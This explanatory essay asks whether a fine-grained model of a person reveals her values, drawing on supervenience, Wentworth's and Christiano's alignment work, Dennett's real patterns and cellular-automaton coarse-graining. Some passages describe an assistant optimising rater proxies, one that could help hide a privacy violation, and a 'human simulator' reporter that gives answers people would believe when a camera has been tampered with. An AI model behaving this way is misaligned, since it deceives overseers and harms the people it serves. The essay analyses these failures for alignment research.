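# Can a fine-grained model of a person reveal what that person values?

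## The question and the terms it needs

A person's values are the things she wants or cares about. A person is a physical system, and in principle someone could model that system closely enough to predict everything she does. Would someone with that model know what she values? Philosophers of mind have long asked the more general question of how facts about small parts relate to facts about minds. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to get AI systems to act on what people want, have a practical reason to ask it too. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano expects ordinary progress in AI to produce systems that predict human behaviour fairly well, and he wants to know what else people will need to understand once they have them.

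Suppose Maria finds her sister's diary on the kitchen table while her sister is out, and leaves it shut. A computer holds a molecule-by-molecule model of the kitchen, the diary and Maria as they were a minute earlier. When someone runs the model forward, the simulated hand moves past the diary and picks up the car keys, just as Maria's did.

A friend of Maria's could have made the same prediction without a computer. The friend knows that Maria respects other people's privacy, which also covers a flatmate's unlocked phone, a colleague's medical records in the printer tray, and devices that nobody has invented yet. The model can handle the phone and the records too, but only if someone sets up and runs each scene. The friend's prediction about the diary matches the model's, and their other predictions may all match too, but the friend still seems to know something that the model's owner doesn't.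 Whether that is true depends partly on the kind of model.

### Three grades of low-level model

A low-level model predicts a person by tracking small parts of her, or small pieces of her behaviour, without using concepts such as wanting or valuing. The size of the parts greatly affects the resources the model would need and what anyone could find in it.

The parts of a physical-grade model are molecules. Nobody has built such a model of a person, or is about to. A brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and is mostly water, so it has on the order of 10²⁵ molecules, and the model would also have to include the rest of Maria and the kitchen. The physical grade is useful as a limiting case because it leaves out no fact that bears on her behaviour. John Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* (2020) uses a simulation of every molecule as a limiting case to argue that a model can contain human values even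 if its users can't point to them.

A neural model tracks neurons, the connections between them and the signals they exchange. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) surveys this work, which has got quite far in worms and flies. Researchers have complete wiring diagrams of the adult fruit fly's brain, with its roughly 140,000 neurons, and models built on them reproduce some known circuit behaviour. The largest piece of human brain imaged finely enough to show single synapses is about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole. Of some 16,000 cells identified in it, people had fully checked the tracing of 104 neurons. Simulations at the scale of a human brain exist, but they use simplified neurons and serve as feasibility tests, and none is a model of a particular person. No one knows which biological details a faithful model needs. If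 it needs the brain's non-neuronal cells, or the slower chemical signals that change how whole circuits respond, a model of neurons and synapses alone will get some things about Maria wrong.

A behavioural model is made up of single responses, each specifying what Maria does or says next given what has happened to her so far. It leaves out her body. The natural way to build one today is to train a neural network on a record of what she has said and done. Christiano describes the ideal version, a lookup table that lists what a person would do after any sequence of observations.

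A trained network can be called "low-level" because nobody writes concepts like "privacy" into it, and training scores it only on its predictions. But the network may come to use something like a notion of privacy internally because that helps it predict. A network that does this is no longer purely low-level, and whether networks do it is an empirical question.

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish sharply between the neural and the behavioural grade. They call a model an emulation if it matches a system's outputs by implementing the same internal causal dynamics, at some chosen level of detail, and a simulation if it matches the outputs without necessarily implementing those dynamics. (Many people use "simulation" for both, as in "molecule-by-molecule simulation".) Their example is a language model trained on a person's diary, which would imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly.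 If asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would most likely make up a plausible one, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there is none. They explain that a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the brain that wrote it.

That is only a thought experiment, but its reasoning seems right for memories. It applies less directly to values. Many different brain states could go with the same respect for privacy, so a record might reveal that value even if it lacks the detail to identify the person's exact brain state.

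### What a high-level regularity is

"Maria respects other people's privacy" is a high-level regularity, meaning a pattern stated in coarse terms that holds across many different low-level situations. It leaves out nearly all the details of those situations. A paper diary, a phone and a test result on a clinic's server have almost nothing in common chemically, but they belong together because each holds something a person would mind others seeing. Conversely, two kitchens could match almost molecule for molecule and still call for different predictions about Maria, if in one of them the sister had said over breakfast that she would like Maria to read the diary.

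The regularity also supports claims about what would have happened. Maria's respect for privacy implies that she would have left this diary shut even if she had been sure that nobody would find out, which a list of the diaries she has left shut does not imply. The regularity also allows exceptions. If her sister went missing, Maria might read the diary and still be someone who respects privacy. A friend who hears the short sentence understands this without being told, because the friend already knows a good deal about people.

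### Supervenience

Philosophers call the dependence of a large pattern on its small parts supervenience. Values supervene on physical facts if no two people can differ in their values without some difference in the physical facts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Mind* quotes David Lewis's formula for the general relation, "no difference of one sort without differences of another sort".

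The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) explains the idea with a perfect forger, who copies an El Greco molecule for molecule. The copy must have the same colours in the same places, because the arrangement of colours supervenes on the paint. But El Greco did not paint the copy, and it will sell for less at auction, because authorship and price depend on facts outside the canvas.

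Supervenience rules out two Marias who are physically identical but differ in that one respects privacy while the other reads people's diaries whenever she is alone. In 1970, Donald Davidson brought the claim that the mental supervenes on the physical to the centre of the philosophy of mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, almost everyone accepts some version of it, even Cartesian dualists, who hold that mind and body are distinct things. They disagree about whether a mental difference without a physical one is impossible only under the actual laws of nature or under any laws. A model that runs on the actual laws needs only the first, weaker claim.

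The diary belongs to Maria's sister, but that is not a fact about the molecules in Maria's head, just as who painted the forged painting is not a fact about its canvas. To be safe, the physical facts therefore have to include Maria's surroundings and her past.

In symbols, write P(x) for the complete physical facts about a person x, surroundings and history included, and V(x) for her values. Supervenience is the claim that

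if P(x) = P(y), then V(x) = V(y).

Equivalently, there is some function f such that V(x) = f(P(x)) for every possible person x. However, a person's values do not determine their physical state. Maria's molecules are in different places on Monday and Tuesday while her respect for privacy stays the same, so f maps an enormous number of physical states to the same set of values.

Knowing that f exists is different from knowing what f is. A supervenience claim by itself means that two kinds of property vary together, but doesn't explain why they do. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Supervenience* records an early worry that supervenience might merely indicate that one thing determines another, rather than being the determination relation itself. So someone can be convinced that the physical facts fix Maria's values and have no idea how to work out her values from those facts.

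A separate supervenience thesis about right and wrong, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics*, is that two actions cannot differ ethically unless they also differ in some natural respect. That thesis concerns what Maria ought to do, while the question about the model concerns only what she values. Her values would be the same even if she were mistaken, for example if a better sister would have opened the diary and seen how unhappy its writer was.

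### Five meanings of "cannot be brute-forced"

Brute-forcing an answer means getting it by simulating, recording or searching every case instead of using a pattern that covers the cases. People who think that values cannot be brute-forced may mean any of five things, and there is no reason to expect all five to be true or all five to be false.

They may mean that the simulation would take too many resources. Molecular simulations typically advance in steps of about a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds), so simulating one second of Maria's brain takes 10¹⁵ steps for each of 10²⁵ molecules, or 10⁴⁰ updates. At 10¹⁸ updates a second, a machine would need about 300 trillion years. For the neural grade, a rough estimate in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* is that scanning one human brain in a year would take about 16,000 microscopes, $1–2 billion in microscope components, and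 1,000 to 2,000 full-time staff to process the tissue. That scan would capture only the brain's structure, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording the activity of every neuron in a living mammal's brain will stay extremely hard for the foreseeable future. A behavioural model needs far fewer resources, but the number of cases still grows fast. Forty yes-or-no features of a situation (is the diary locked, is the sister abroad) already make about a trillion situations. These practical limits have no bearing on what a finished model would contain.

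A different complaint is that no record of behaviour covers new cases. A video of Maria's whole life has no scene with a device invented after her death. The underlying logical point, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Bertrand Russell, is that no number of particular facts yields a general fact by deduction alone. This holds even though general facts supervene on particular ones, meaning that two worlds cannot differ in which generalisations hold without differing in some instance. Deducing the generalisation also requires the premise that there are no other instances. For Maria that premise is false, because her respect for privacy extends to situations she never meets. The complaint is clearly good against a recording, but a model that can run a scene nobody has recorded needs its own assessment.

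Even complete data about a person may fit several sets of values. The shut diary fits respect for privacy, but it also fits a strong wish to read the diary together with a stronger fear of getting caught. Watching Maria when she is certain that nobody will know might distinguish the two, unless she is never certain of that. The usual term for this problem is underdetermination, and Christiano thinks it is a deep one. He regards the problem of working out what the person wants as wide open even with the complete lookup table and unlimited computing power.

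One could also object that even if every run comes out right, the pattern appears in none of them. Each run of the molecular model ends in a list of positions and velocities. To tell from the list that a diary stayed shut, somebody has to know which molecules make up the diary and what counts as shut. Identifying respect for privacy takes much more. *Is my result wrong?*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, compares the task to getting files off a simulated computer. Even if one defines the files as whatever appears when someone clicks on the file viewer, one still has to say what a click is and how a pattern of photons translates into a file. The comparison is fair, and a little encouraging, since people do get files off computers. But engineers can say what a file is because they designed the computer, and nobody designed Maria. This problem also differs from the case of the timid Maria who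 longs to read the diary, where two candidate values compete to explain the same behaviour, because there are no candidate values to compare until someone interprets the output in terms of values.

Finally, "values" may mean the values that Maria would hold after reflection. Suppose she doesn't read other people's diaries but looks through her partner's phone when she feels insecure. On reflection, she might condemn looking through the phone, or she might decide that people who love each other should have no secrets and that her rule about diaries was the mistake. Her brain today need not show that conclusion the way it shows whether she is asleep. There could still be a fact about what she would conclude, and someone could look for it by running the model through the reflection. But they would have to choose which reflection to run, and a week alone might lead Maria to one view and a long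 argument with her sister to another. Her present physical state would then determine the result of each process, but not which result counts as her values.

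## Why containing values is not the same as pointing to them

A molecular model that predicts everything Maria will do also predicts what she will do because of her values. Wentworth starts from this in *Alignment By Default*. These predictions are correct because the simulated molecules are arranged like her real ones, so whatever in that arrangement makes her respect privacy is also in the simulation. The model therefore contains her values in exactly the way her body does, and Wentworth accepts that in this sense it has learned them.

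A molecule-level model of Maria contains her values, but nothing in it is labelled "value". The embedding of her values is the way the molecules realise them, and knowing it means knowing which arrangements of molecules count as respecting privacy, for example. The model gives the arrangement but not that rule. For Wentworth, pointing to values means specifying their embedding so that something else can use them, for example as a goal. Suppose an engineer wants to build an assistant that acts as Maria would want. The program needs an expression that takes a predicted future and returns how well it suits her. The engineer can't write "Maria's values" there because the model has no variable of that name, so the expression would have to be about molecules.

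Wentworth concludes that predictive power alone does not define human values. The model makes predictions by repeatedly applying a rule, T, that takes the state of the simulation at one moment to its state at the next. This process never uses f, the function from physical facts to values. Suppose two people propose different candidates for f. According to f₁, Maria valued her sister's privacy this morning, and according to f₂, she valued picking up car keys. The second candidate is implausible, but the model's predictions can't be used to reject it because they are the same under both. Improving the model improves T but doesn't help anyone choose f.

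He adds that the kind of model makes no difference. Any model with enough general predictive power has to cover the parts of the world that make up people, so it contains their values somewhere. The predictive power has to be general, because a model that only predicts how plasma behaves in a fusion reactor can do that very well and contain nothing about Maria.

### Trees, diamonds and values

Wentworth's example of a forest suggests that the gap between containing something and pointing to it isn't peculiar to values. A molecular model of a forest contains every tree and predicts which branches will come down in a storm, but it has no list of trees. To count them, somebody needs a rule for which molecules belong to a tree, and the rule has to cover lichen on the bark, dead branches that haven't fallen yet, and two trunks growing from one root. Nobody has written that rule in terms of molecules,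 although nearly everyone can recognise a tree.

Some embeddings are easy to write down. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a predictor that stores what is at each point (x, y, z) in space, while a person thinks of a diamond as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" or "out of the country". A program can loop over the points until it finds the diamond, then check which of the person's options covers those coordinates. This program is a complete embedding of the diamond's location, and it takes a few lines. It wouldn't be much harder to write if the model contained only atoms, since a diamond is carbon in a regular lattice.

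Trees are harder to point to than diamonds, and values are probably harder still. Someone who proposes a rule for identifying trees can check it against some trees, but Wentworth concedes in *Alignment By Default* that people don't yet know what type of thing values are. They might be a ranking of outcomes or a set of rules. He doubts that they are a utility function, which gives every outcome a single score, and he is not confident that researchers would recognise the right embedding if they saw it.

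The forest example is also somewhat encouraging, because neural networks trained only to predict often have a simple internal signal for trees. Wentworth thinks this is because "tree" is a natural concept for any predictor with limited resources, and he gives about a 70% chance that values have a simple embedding too.

### The koala objection

In 2020 Wentworth defended the distinction in a long exchange of online comments with John Maxwell about GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of that year. GPT-3 had learned a great deal about people just from predicting text. Maxwell thought this weakened an old reason for expecting trouble from AI, which was that human values are too complicated and accidental for a machine to discover by itself. Wentworth answered that prediction had never been the difficulty, since a system can learn all of this and still leave its users with no way to point to the values.

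Maxwell replied that this argument would also rule out transfer learning, which engineers use routinely. They take a network trained on one task and adapt it to another, usually with far fewer examples than they would need from scratch. This wouldn't work if people couldn't get at the knowledge inside a network. His example was a network trained to tell apart many kinds of animal, none of them marsupials. It has learned features that could be combined to represent a koala, and after some further training on marsupials it recognises koalas. Maxwell granted that values might be harder to locate than koalas, but he thought the difference was one of degree. A language model even starts with an advantage, since its training text is full of people discussing what they value.

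A trained network can greatly reduce the number of labels needed to identify a concept. Forty yes-or-no features make about a trillion situations. In the barest sense, a concept is any way of sorting those situations into the ones it covers and the ones it doesn't, so there are about 2 to the power of a trillion concepts. Someone who allows all of them needs a label for every situation, because labels for some situations don't determine the others. But if a network already contains a million concepts, including the right one, about twenty well-chosen yes-or-no labels could be enough, because each can halve the list and 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million.

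A reviewer of *Alignment By Default* makes a similar point in terms of learning theory. Labels are scarce and unlabelled observations are plentiful, but a learner needs fewer labels if what it has learned from the observations makes the labelling rule simple to state. Another reviewer imagines a stranger who speaks no language you know and points to one power outlet and then another. You take him to mean power outlets. It doesn't occur to you that he might mean places you shouldn't touch with a screwdriver, though his examples fit both.

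Wentworth first answered that "dog" and "koala" are less abstract than "human values". Values require a notion of humans and then a notion of humans wanting things, and he thought the notion of wanting took an entirely different kind of model from one that recognises dogs. That may be right, but it supports his argument only if networks don't acquire a notion of wanting, and training them to predict what people write seems likely to produce one. He soon agreed that his point about values also applied to koalas, and that both concepts would probably be useful to a network under a wide range of conditions. He still disputed what would happen outside that range.

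### The process behind the label

The labels on a network's training photos come from people who looked at each photo and typed a word. Wentworth argued that a system can predict labels better by modelling this process than by using the concept of a koala. Suppose labellers get 20 of 1,000 photos wrong, and 15 of those errors come from one man who mistakes wombats for koalas. A network with a perfect concept of a koala predicts 980 of the labels. A network that also models this man's habit, and can tell which photos he labelled, predicts 995. The other five errors are typing slips, which neither network can predict. In Wentworth's limiting case, the learner has a physical model of the whole scene, including the labellers, and would predict some of the slips too.

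The difference is harmless with koalas. But suppose the engineer hires raters to watch clips of Maria's life and mark whether things are going as she would wish. One night her sister reads Maria's diary and puts it back where it was. The raters see a calm breakfast the next morning and mark the day as fine, though Maria would mind very much what her sister did. A network that represents what raters notice therefore predicts this label better than one that represents what Maria wants. If the assistant's goal is whatever best predicts the ratings, the assistant can do just as well by helping the sister hide what she did as by stopping her.

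The ratings are a proxy for values, a measurable stand-in that can differ from them. When someone aims at a proxy, it stops being a good measure, an effect usually called Goodhart's law. Wentworth therefore held that labelled examples can't close the gap between containing values and pointing to them, even in principle. Labels turn the search for f back into the task of predicting labels.

Maxwell suspected that this was an ordinary statistical problem that could be checked in the standard way, by holding back some of the data and testing the network on it. But the held-back labels come from the same labellers, so a network that models the labellers will pass the check. Wentworth thought the data unambiguously favour the proxy, rather than leaving the answer open.

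Wentworth builds on this with a trade-off between compute and accuracy, in which lower-level models generally predict better but take more compute to run. Today's networks don't have enough compute to track molecules, so they have to use abstractions such as "koala". With more compute, training will favour lower-level models. The limit is a learner that starts from the laws of physics, assigns a probability to every possible arrangement of matter and revises the probabilities after each observation. Wentworth regards this as the best possible predictor, so he expects anything that keeps improving at prediction to eventually behave like it. Such a learner doesn't need the concept "koala", and nobody knows how close to this limit a network would get before dropping it. He compared the situation to building a wooden truss bridge, which is sure to fail beyond some length, without knowing what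 that length is.

This step has a gap. A system that behaves like the best predictor makes the same predictions, but by Wentworth's own argument, predictions don't determine how to describe what is going on inside it. The system could match the best predictor's output and still contain a working notion of koalas. Wentworth can fairly answer that if training rewards only prediction, nothing would keep the notion there.

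### Designing for more than prediction

Maxwell didn't see why anyone should build a system that throws away its abstract concepts once it can do physics. He suggested keeping many different models that all fit the data. People seem to do something similar. Someone may define a sandwich carefully, then see an odd case and say the definition must be wrong. Maxwell took this to show that people have more than one way of telling what a sandwich is. Wentworth thought it showed only that the definition had poorly described the one concept they had. He added that even if a concept is spread over several models, one still has to specify which models.

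Where the models disagree, Maxwell would use active learning, which means asking people to label the most informative cases. This works when the labellers can tell which model is right, as a zoologist could if two models disagreed about a wombat. But if the models disagree about whether Maria's night went well, the question goes to the raters, who saw nothing wrong. Active learning can't correct mistakes that all the labellers share.

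His more cautious suggestion was to have the system act only when all its notions of human values agree. That would handle the diary case better, since a model of what Maria wants would rule out letting her sister read it even if the model of the raters allowed it. But this works only if the right model is among those the system considers, and the assistant would also hold back from many things Maria would have welcomed.

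Another commenter proposed transferring the concept from a weaker network to a stronger one. Engineers would take a network with an identifiable signal for koalas and train another model to find what reproduces that signal in the stronger system, even if that system was a physics simulation. They could generate as many labelled examples as their computing power allowed. But the weaker network would supply the labels, so the search would reproduce its mistakes about wombats.

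Wentworth replied to proposals like these that anyone who gives up pure prediction needs another standard for judging whether a system has the right abstractions. An improvised standard may work for a while and then fail as systems grow, and nobody would know in advance when. Asking for a standard is reasonable, but it doesn't show that none exists. Wentworth also admitted during the exchange that he hadn't separated the claim that a method fails on present systems from the claim that it will fail eventually. Transfer learning is good evidence against the first claim but provides little evidence about the second.

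### When the labels are correct

The wombat argument depends on mistakes, but Christiano and colleagues look at what happens without them. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part predicts what the security camera will show. Another part, the reporter, answers people's questions, such as whether the diamond is still there. Engineers train the reporter on scenes simple enough for people to be sure of the answers, and hope it will also answer truthfully about scenes people can't understand.

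Two very different reporters would do well in this training. A direct translator puts the predictor's internal state into human terms, as the loop over coordinates does. A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video and answers with that. If the people ever make a mistake, training favours the human simulator, because it copies the mistake. Otherwise, the two reporters give identical answers on the training examples and have the same loss, the error score that training reduces. Christiano and colleagues think it is not obvious which reporter training would find.

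Correct labels therefore remove Wentworth's reason for expecting the process behind the label to be chosen over the concept, but they don't favor the concept either, so something other than accuracy has to decide between them. The two reporters give different answers when a thief tampers with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond, but people can't label such scenes correctly because the tampering fools them. The same is true of the night with Maria's diary.

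This affects how much one can conclude from a language model's good answers. *evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* makes a later version of Maxwell's objection, claiming that GPT-4 answers ethical questions reasonably, follows the intention behind instructions, and is probably on the way to identifying human values about as well as humans do. On ordinary questions, though, a network that represents what is good for people gives much the same answers as one that represents what people would say is good for them. Whether that is a problem depends on the standard the assistant has to meet. Maria's friends would also have misread the calm breakfast, so an assistant that only has to match a good friend could make the same mistake and still be adequate.

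### When compute is limited

No real network has anywhere near the compute that Wentworth's limiting case needs. But a model of the labeller can still compete with the intended concept, because that model can be simple. It takes almost no capacity to represent "this labeller mistakes wombats for koalas", and Wentworth said that his argument doesn't require modelling all the way down to physics.

Limited compute does change what the rival model looks like. A network that can't simulate the labeller's brain needs a simpler way to predict what he types, and the obvious one is to work out whether the animal is a koala and then correct for his habits. Similarly, a model of the raters that uses little compute would probably include their idea of what Maria wants. The concept is then part of the model of the process. Someone who can examine the network's internals might find it there, before the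 corrections are applied, but the output alone gives only the corrected version.

The plan in *Alignment By Default* relies on limits like these. Engineers would start with a network that already has a simple embedding of values from predicting the world, then train it further on noisy data about what people want. With luck, the further training would use the existing concept of values, because working out exactly how the data came about would be too hard. This requires data good enough to make values the best available guess, but poor enough to hide the details of how people collected them. Wentworth says that this range of data quality may not exist, and gives the plan a 10–20% chance of working even if the simple embedding is there. More compute would presumably narrow the range, since it makes the collection process easier to model.

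### When training rewards compression

If training rewards short descriptions as well as accurate ones, it could still favour the same low-level model that pure prediction does, provided the learner has unlimited computing power. Wentworth's ideal learner starts from physical laws and a probability distribution over arrangements of molecules, which may both be short to write down. All the difficulty is in the computing. The learner doesn't list the molecules in Maria's brain, which even at one bit per molecule would take about a billion times as much data as a video of her whole life.

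The result is different if compute is also limited. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells in which a fixed rule turns each cell on or off according to its neighbours. The rule is very short, but running it produces objects that nobody wrote into it, such as gliders, which are small patterns that travel across the grid. An observer with unlimited compute can predict the grid just by running the rule, but one with limited compute does better to learn what kinds of object there are and how they move.

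Their measure, epiplexity, puts this in terms of description length. For data D and a compute budget t, take the model m that minimises

length of m + length of D when encoded with the help of m,

counting only models that run within t. The epiplexity of the data is the length of the winning model, and the other term is what looks random to an observer with that budget. With a huge budget, the winner for the Game of Life can be the rule itself. With a small one, the rule is too slow to use over long stretches, and the winner needs to include facts about gliders. So an observer with less compute can end up with more structure in its model than there was in the process that produced the data.

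If respect for privacy is like a glider, keeping it helps a network under both pressures, because one compact notion covers the diary, the phone and the medical records. Wentworth found this kind of benefit missing from pure prediction. The benefit shrinks as the budget grows, which fits what he said about scaling. It also isn't specific to values. Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity measures how much structure a model extracts, whether or not it is relevant to a particular task, so structure in the habits of raters counts too.

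Compression can even favour the wrong reporter. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a review of proposals for the problem of the diamond and the camera, discusses cases in which the human simulator is much simpler and faster than the direct translator. The simulator needs a description of how a person draws conclusions from a video, which stays the same size however large the predictor becomes, while the translator needs a description of how the predictor represents the vault, which can grow with the predictor. But the translator can reuse the predictor's computation, whereas the simulator has to compute the person's beliefs from the video. Which is simpler and faster depends largely on how much the predictor's terms differ from a person's. The translator has little to translate if the predictor already tracks diamonds and doors, but it has to include the whole embedding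 if the predictor tracks molecules instead.

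## Patterns that show only in coarse variables

In *True Believers* (1981), the philosopher Daniel Dennett imagined Martians so good at physics that they predict people the way an engineer predicts a thermostat, without supposing that anyone believes or wants anything. Dennett thought they would still miss something objective, even though they could predict everything Maria does and might see no reason to translate molecules into human terms.

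In Dennett's example, a stockbroker orders 500 shares in General Motors. The Martians predict each movement of his fingers on the telephone and each vibration of his vocal cords. But he could have dialled with another finger or chosen other words, or a different broker could have placed the order, and the market would have behaved the same way. Dennett says the Martians have missed a real pattern if they don't see that all these physical events would have been the same order.

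The Martians could still predict the market correctly in every one of those variants, but they would have to simulate each one, as the owner of Maria's molecular model has to simulate each new scene.

### The intentional stance

The Martians don't use what Dennett called the intentional stance. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021) contrasts it with two other ways of predicting what things do. Someone taking the physical stance predicts an object's behavior from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. With the design stance, they ignore the make-up and assume the object will do what its designer meant it to do, which is how most people predict their computers. With the intentional stance, they treat the object as a rational agent. They work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world, and what it ought to want, then predict that it will do whatever would get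 it what it wants if its beliefs were true.

Dennett's starting rule for beliefs is to assume that the agent believes every truth that its experience has made available and that matters to its interests. jbkjr gives the example of people discussing AI in a pub while a television shows a football match. Those who care only about AI will come away with beliefs about the conversation and few about the match. For wants, the predictor starts with what nearly everyone wants, such as food, comfort and the absence of pain. The predictor then allows for the ways the agent falls short of perfect rationality.

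The stance often predicts outcomes better than the steps that lead to them. Almost anyone could have predicted that Garry Kasparov would beat a beginner at chess without being able to predict his moves.

On jbkjr's reading, Dennett held that whether something is an agent always depends on the observer, but that how well the intentional stance works on it for a given observer is an objective matter. On this view, agency is a feature of behaviour, whereas some researchers look for agents in the mechanism that produces the behaviour.

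### When a pattern is real

Dennett proposed in *Real Patterns* (1991) that a pattern is real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than listing the data piece by piece, whether or not anyone has found that description.

He illustrated the test with six pictures, each made of ten rows of ninety dots. All six began with the same black and white stripes, and he added a different amount of random noise to each. Listing a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. With 1 per cent noise, about nine dots are wrong. Ten bits are enough to give a dot's position, so "stripes ten dots wide, except for these nine dots" takes about 90 bits plus whatever it takes to specify the stripes. With 50 per cent noise, each dot is in effect a coin toss, so the stripes are gone and almost certainly no description is much shorter than the list.

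Suppose Maria has had 1,000 chances to look at something private and has taken 30 of them. Listing all her choices takes 1,000 bits. "She doesn't look, except on these 30 occasions" takes 300 bits for the exceptions, plus the length of the sentence. The second description is shorter, so her respect for privacy passes the test. It passes for the Martians too, because the test doesn't depend on whether anyone needs the shorter description.

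That sentence is short only for someone who already has the notion of something private, and defining that notion in terms of molecules would take far more than the 700 bits it saves here. But the same definition also helps to describe everyone Maria knows, so its length is spread over many descriptions.

A more serious objection is that observers can choose different patterns in the same data. Suppose Maria's flatmate says that she respects privacy, and her oldest friend says that she respects privacy unless she thinks someone is in danger. If the extra clause accounts for 20 of the 30 exceptions, it saves 200 bits. Both descriptions are shorter than the list, so both patterns are real. Dennett accepted this, and pointed out that two observers who see different patterns in the same data, one simpler but with more errors, could both make money by betting on what comes next. He also accepted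 that two ways of attributing beliefs to a person might even make different predictions, with no deeper fact that makes one of them right.

This concession matters little for predicting Maria's behaviour but a lot for learning what she values. If the flatmate is right, Maria lapsed on those 20 occasions, and an assistant should help her to stop. If the friend is right, she was acting on something she cares about. The friend's account compresses the record further, but that doesn't show it is right. Suppose the other ten exceptions all fell on days when Maria had slept badly. Adding "or unless she is tired" would then compress the record further too, but hardly anyone would call that one of her values.

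Charlie Steiner, who writes about how machines could learn what people value, argued in a comment on jbkjr's post that more than one intentional-stance view can fit the same human. Which view an observer arrives at, he wrote, depends partly on the environment and on what the observer wants from the model. Wentworth's theory of natural latents, which is about when two modellers must share a concept, is one attempt to limit how much these views can vary.

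### A coarse law worked out by hand

It is hard to check how a coarse pattern follows from fine details in a person, but in a cellular automaton it can be done with pencil and paper. The simplest kind is a row of cells, each 0 or 1. At every step, each cell takes a new value that depends only on its neighbourhood, meaning its left neighbour, itself and its right neighbour. There are eight possible neighbourhoods and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules, numbered from 0 to 255. In rule 146, a cell becomes 1 if its neighbourhood is 111, 100 or 001, and 0 otherwise. Most starting rows produce a pattern that looks random.

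Solid runs of 1s are an exception. Three 1s in a row can come only from five 1s in a row at the previous step. Each of the three cells must have had the neighbourhood 111, 100 or 001, and these neighbourhoods overlap. If the leftmost was 100, the next began with 00, so it was 001. The third then began with 01, and no neighbourhood beginning with 01 gives a 1. If the leftmost was 001, the next began with 01, which fails for the same reason. So the leftmost was 111, the next began with 11 and must also have been 111, and the same holds for the third.

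By the same reasoning, five 1s in a row can come only from seven, and seven only from nine. So three neighboring cells are all 1 after three steps only if they and the three cells on either side were all 1 at the start. The reverse also holds, since nine 1s in a row leave at least seven after one step, then five, then three.

Now divide the row into blocks of three. Write 1 for a block if all its cells are 1 and 0 if not, and look only at every third step. A block will be 1 next time exactly when it and both its neighbouring blocks are 1 now. This is rule 128, in which a cell becomes 1 only if its neighbourhood is 111. Here is a short run, with 0s everywhere beyond the cells shown:

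| Step | Rule 146, in blocks of three | Coarse row |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 010 111 111 111 001 | 0 1 1 1 0 |
| 1 | 100 011 111 110 110 | |
| 2 | 010 101 111 100 000 | |
| 3 | 000 000 111 010 000 | 0 0 1 0 0 |

Applying rule 128 once to 0 1 1 1 0 gives 0 0 1 0 0, the same result as running rule 146 for three steps and then reading off the blocks.

Rule 128 is simple enough to predict without running it. Every run of 1s loses one cell at each end per step, so a run of 1,001 coarse cells disappears at coarse step 501, which is step 1,503 of the fine system. This prediction doesn't require knowing the states of the cells around the run.

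Most other maps do not give a coarse rule that works. Suppose a block of three cells becomes 1 if most of its cells are 1. The rows 111 111 111 and 110 110 110 then both become 1 1 1. But after three steps of rule 146, the middle block is 111 in the first case and 000 in the second, so no coarse rule could predict both outcomes.

The coarse law follows from the fine one, since it can be derived using only the three neighbourhoods that give a 1. Yet a computer running rule 146 prints only rows of 0s and 1s, and rule 128 appears in neither its program nor its output. To find rule 128, someone has to think of looking at solid blocks of three at every third step.

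### Searching for the map

A block of three cells has eight possible contents, and a map sends each of them to 0 or 1, so there are 2⁸ = 256 maps. Two of these are useless because they send everything to the same value. A block of five has 32 possible contents, which gives 2³² maps, or about 4.3 billion. A block of seven gives about 3.4 × 10³⁸.

The rule 146 example comes from Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*. They looked for a coarse version of each of the 256 rules, sometimes allowing more than two symbols in the coarse row, and found one for 240. They could check every two-symbol map only for blocks of up to four cells. In a longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, they suspect that they failed on the other 16 because they lacked computing power.

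Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, made the search much faster by building each map one block at a time. As soon as the values chosen so far break the required match between fine and coarse, their program drops every map that shares those values. It searched blocks of seven on an ordinary laptop and found 56 new coarse-grainings. Checking every complete map at a thousand per second would have taken more than 10²⁷ years. Song and Grochow leave open whether the general problem belongs to a class of very hard problems, which would suggest that finding a pattern may take some brute force even if using it saves people from brute force later.

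There is some reason to expect coarse laws to be common. Israeli and Goldenfeld could coarse-grain about a third of the 256 rules using blocks of only two cells. When they instead drew random rules for single cells with four possible values, the same number as a two-cell block has, they succeeded about once in 16 million tries. They think the difference arises because all 64 entries in a real block rule's table follow from the eight outputs of the original rule. Larger blocks make more of the table redundant, and numerical experiments led them to conclude that nearly every automaton has a coarse version at a large enough scale. They haven't proved this, and many of those coarse versions are trivial.

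### Coarse laws over systems with no shortcut

Stephen Wolfram, who studied and classified these automata, called a process computationally irreducible if nobody can predict its state much faster than by running it. Predicting the state of such a system after a million steps takes about a million steps of computing. Wolfram suggested that irreducible processes are common in nature and that this is why complex systems are so hard to model.

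Israeli and Goldenfeld reply that people rarely want every detail. Their proven case is rule 110, which can carry out any computation a computer can, so there is no general shortcut for predicting its long-run behaviour. But the sequence 01010 never appears in it after the starting row. If one maps that block to 1 and every other block of five cells to 0, the coarse row is all 0s from the first coarse step onwards, a prediction that is always correct but almost worthless.

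Israeli and Goldenfeld report a better example in their longer paper, a 14-symbol automaton designed by Albert and Culik that can simulate every other automaton. Albert and Culik left part of its rule unspecified. When Israeli and Goldenfeld filled the gaps with an instruction to leave the cell unchanged, they found a four-symbol coarse version in which nothing ever changes. This version represents three kinds of lasting structure and leaves out everything else. Rule 146 has a more interesting coarse law, but nobody has proved that rule 146 is irreducible.

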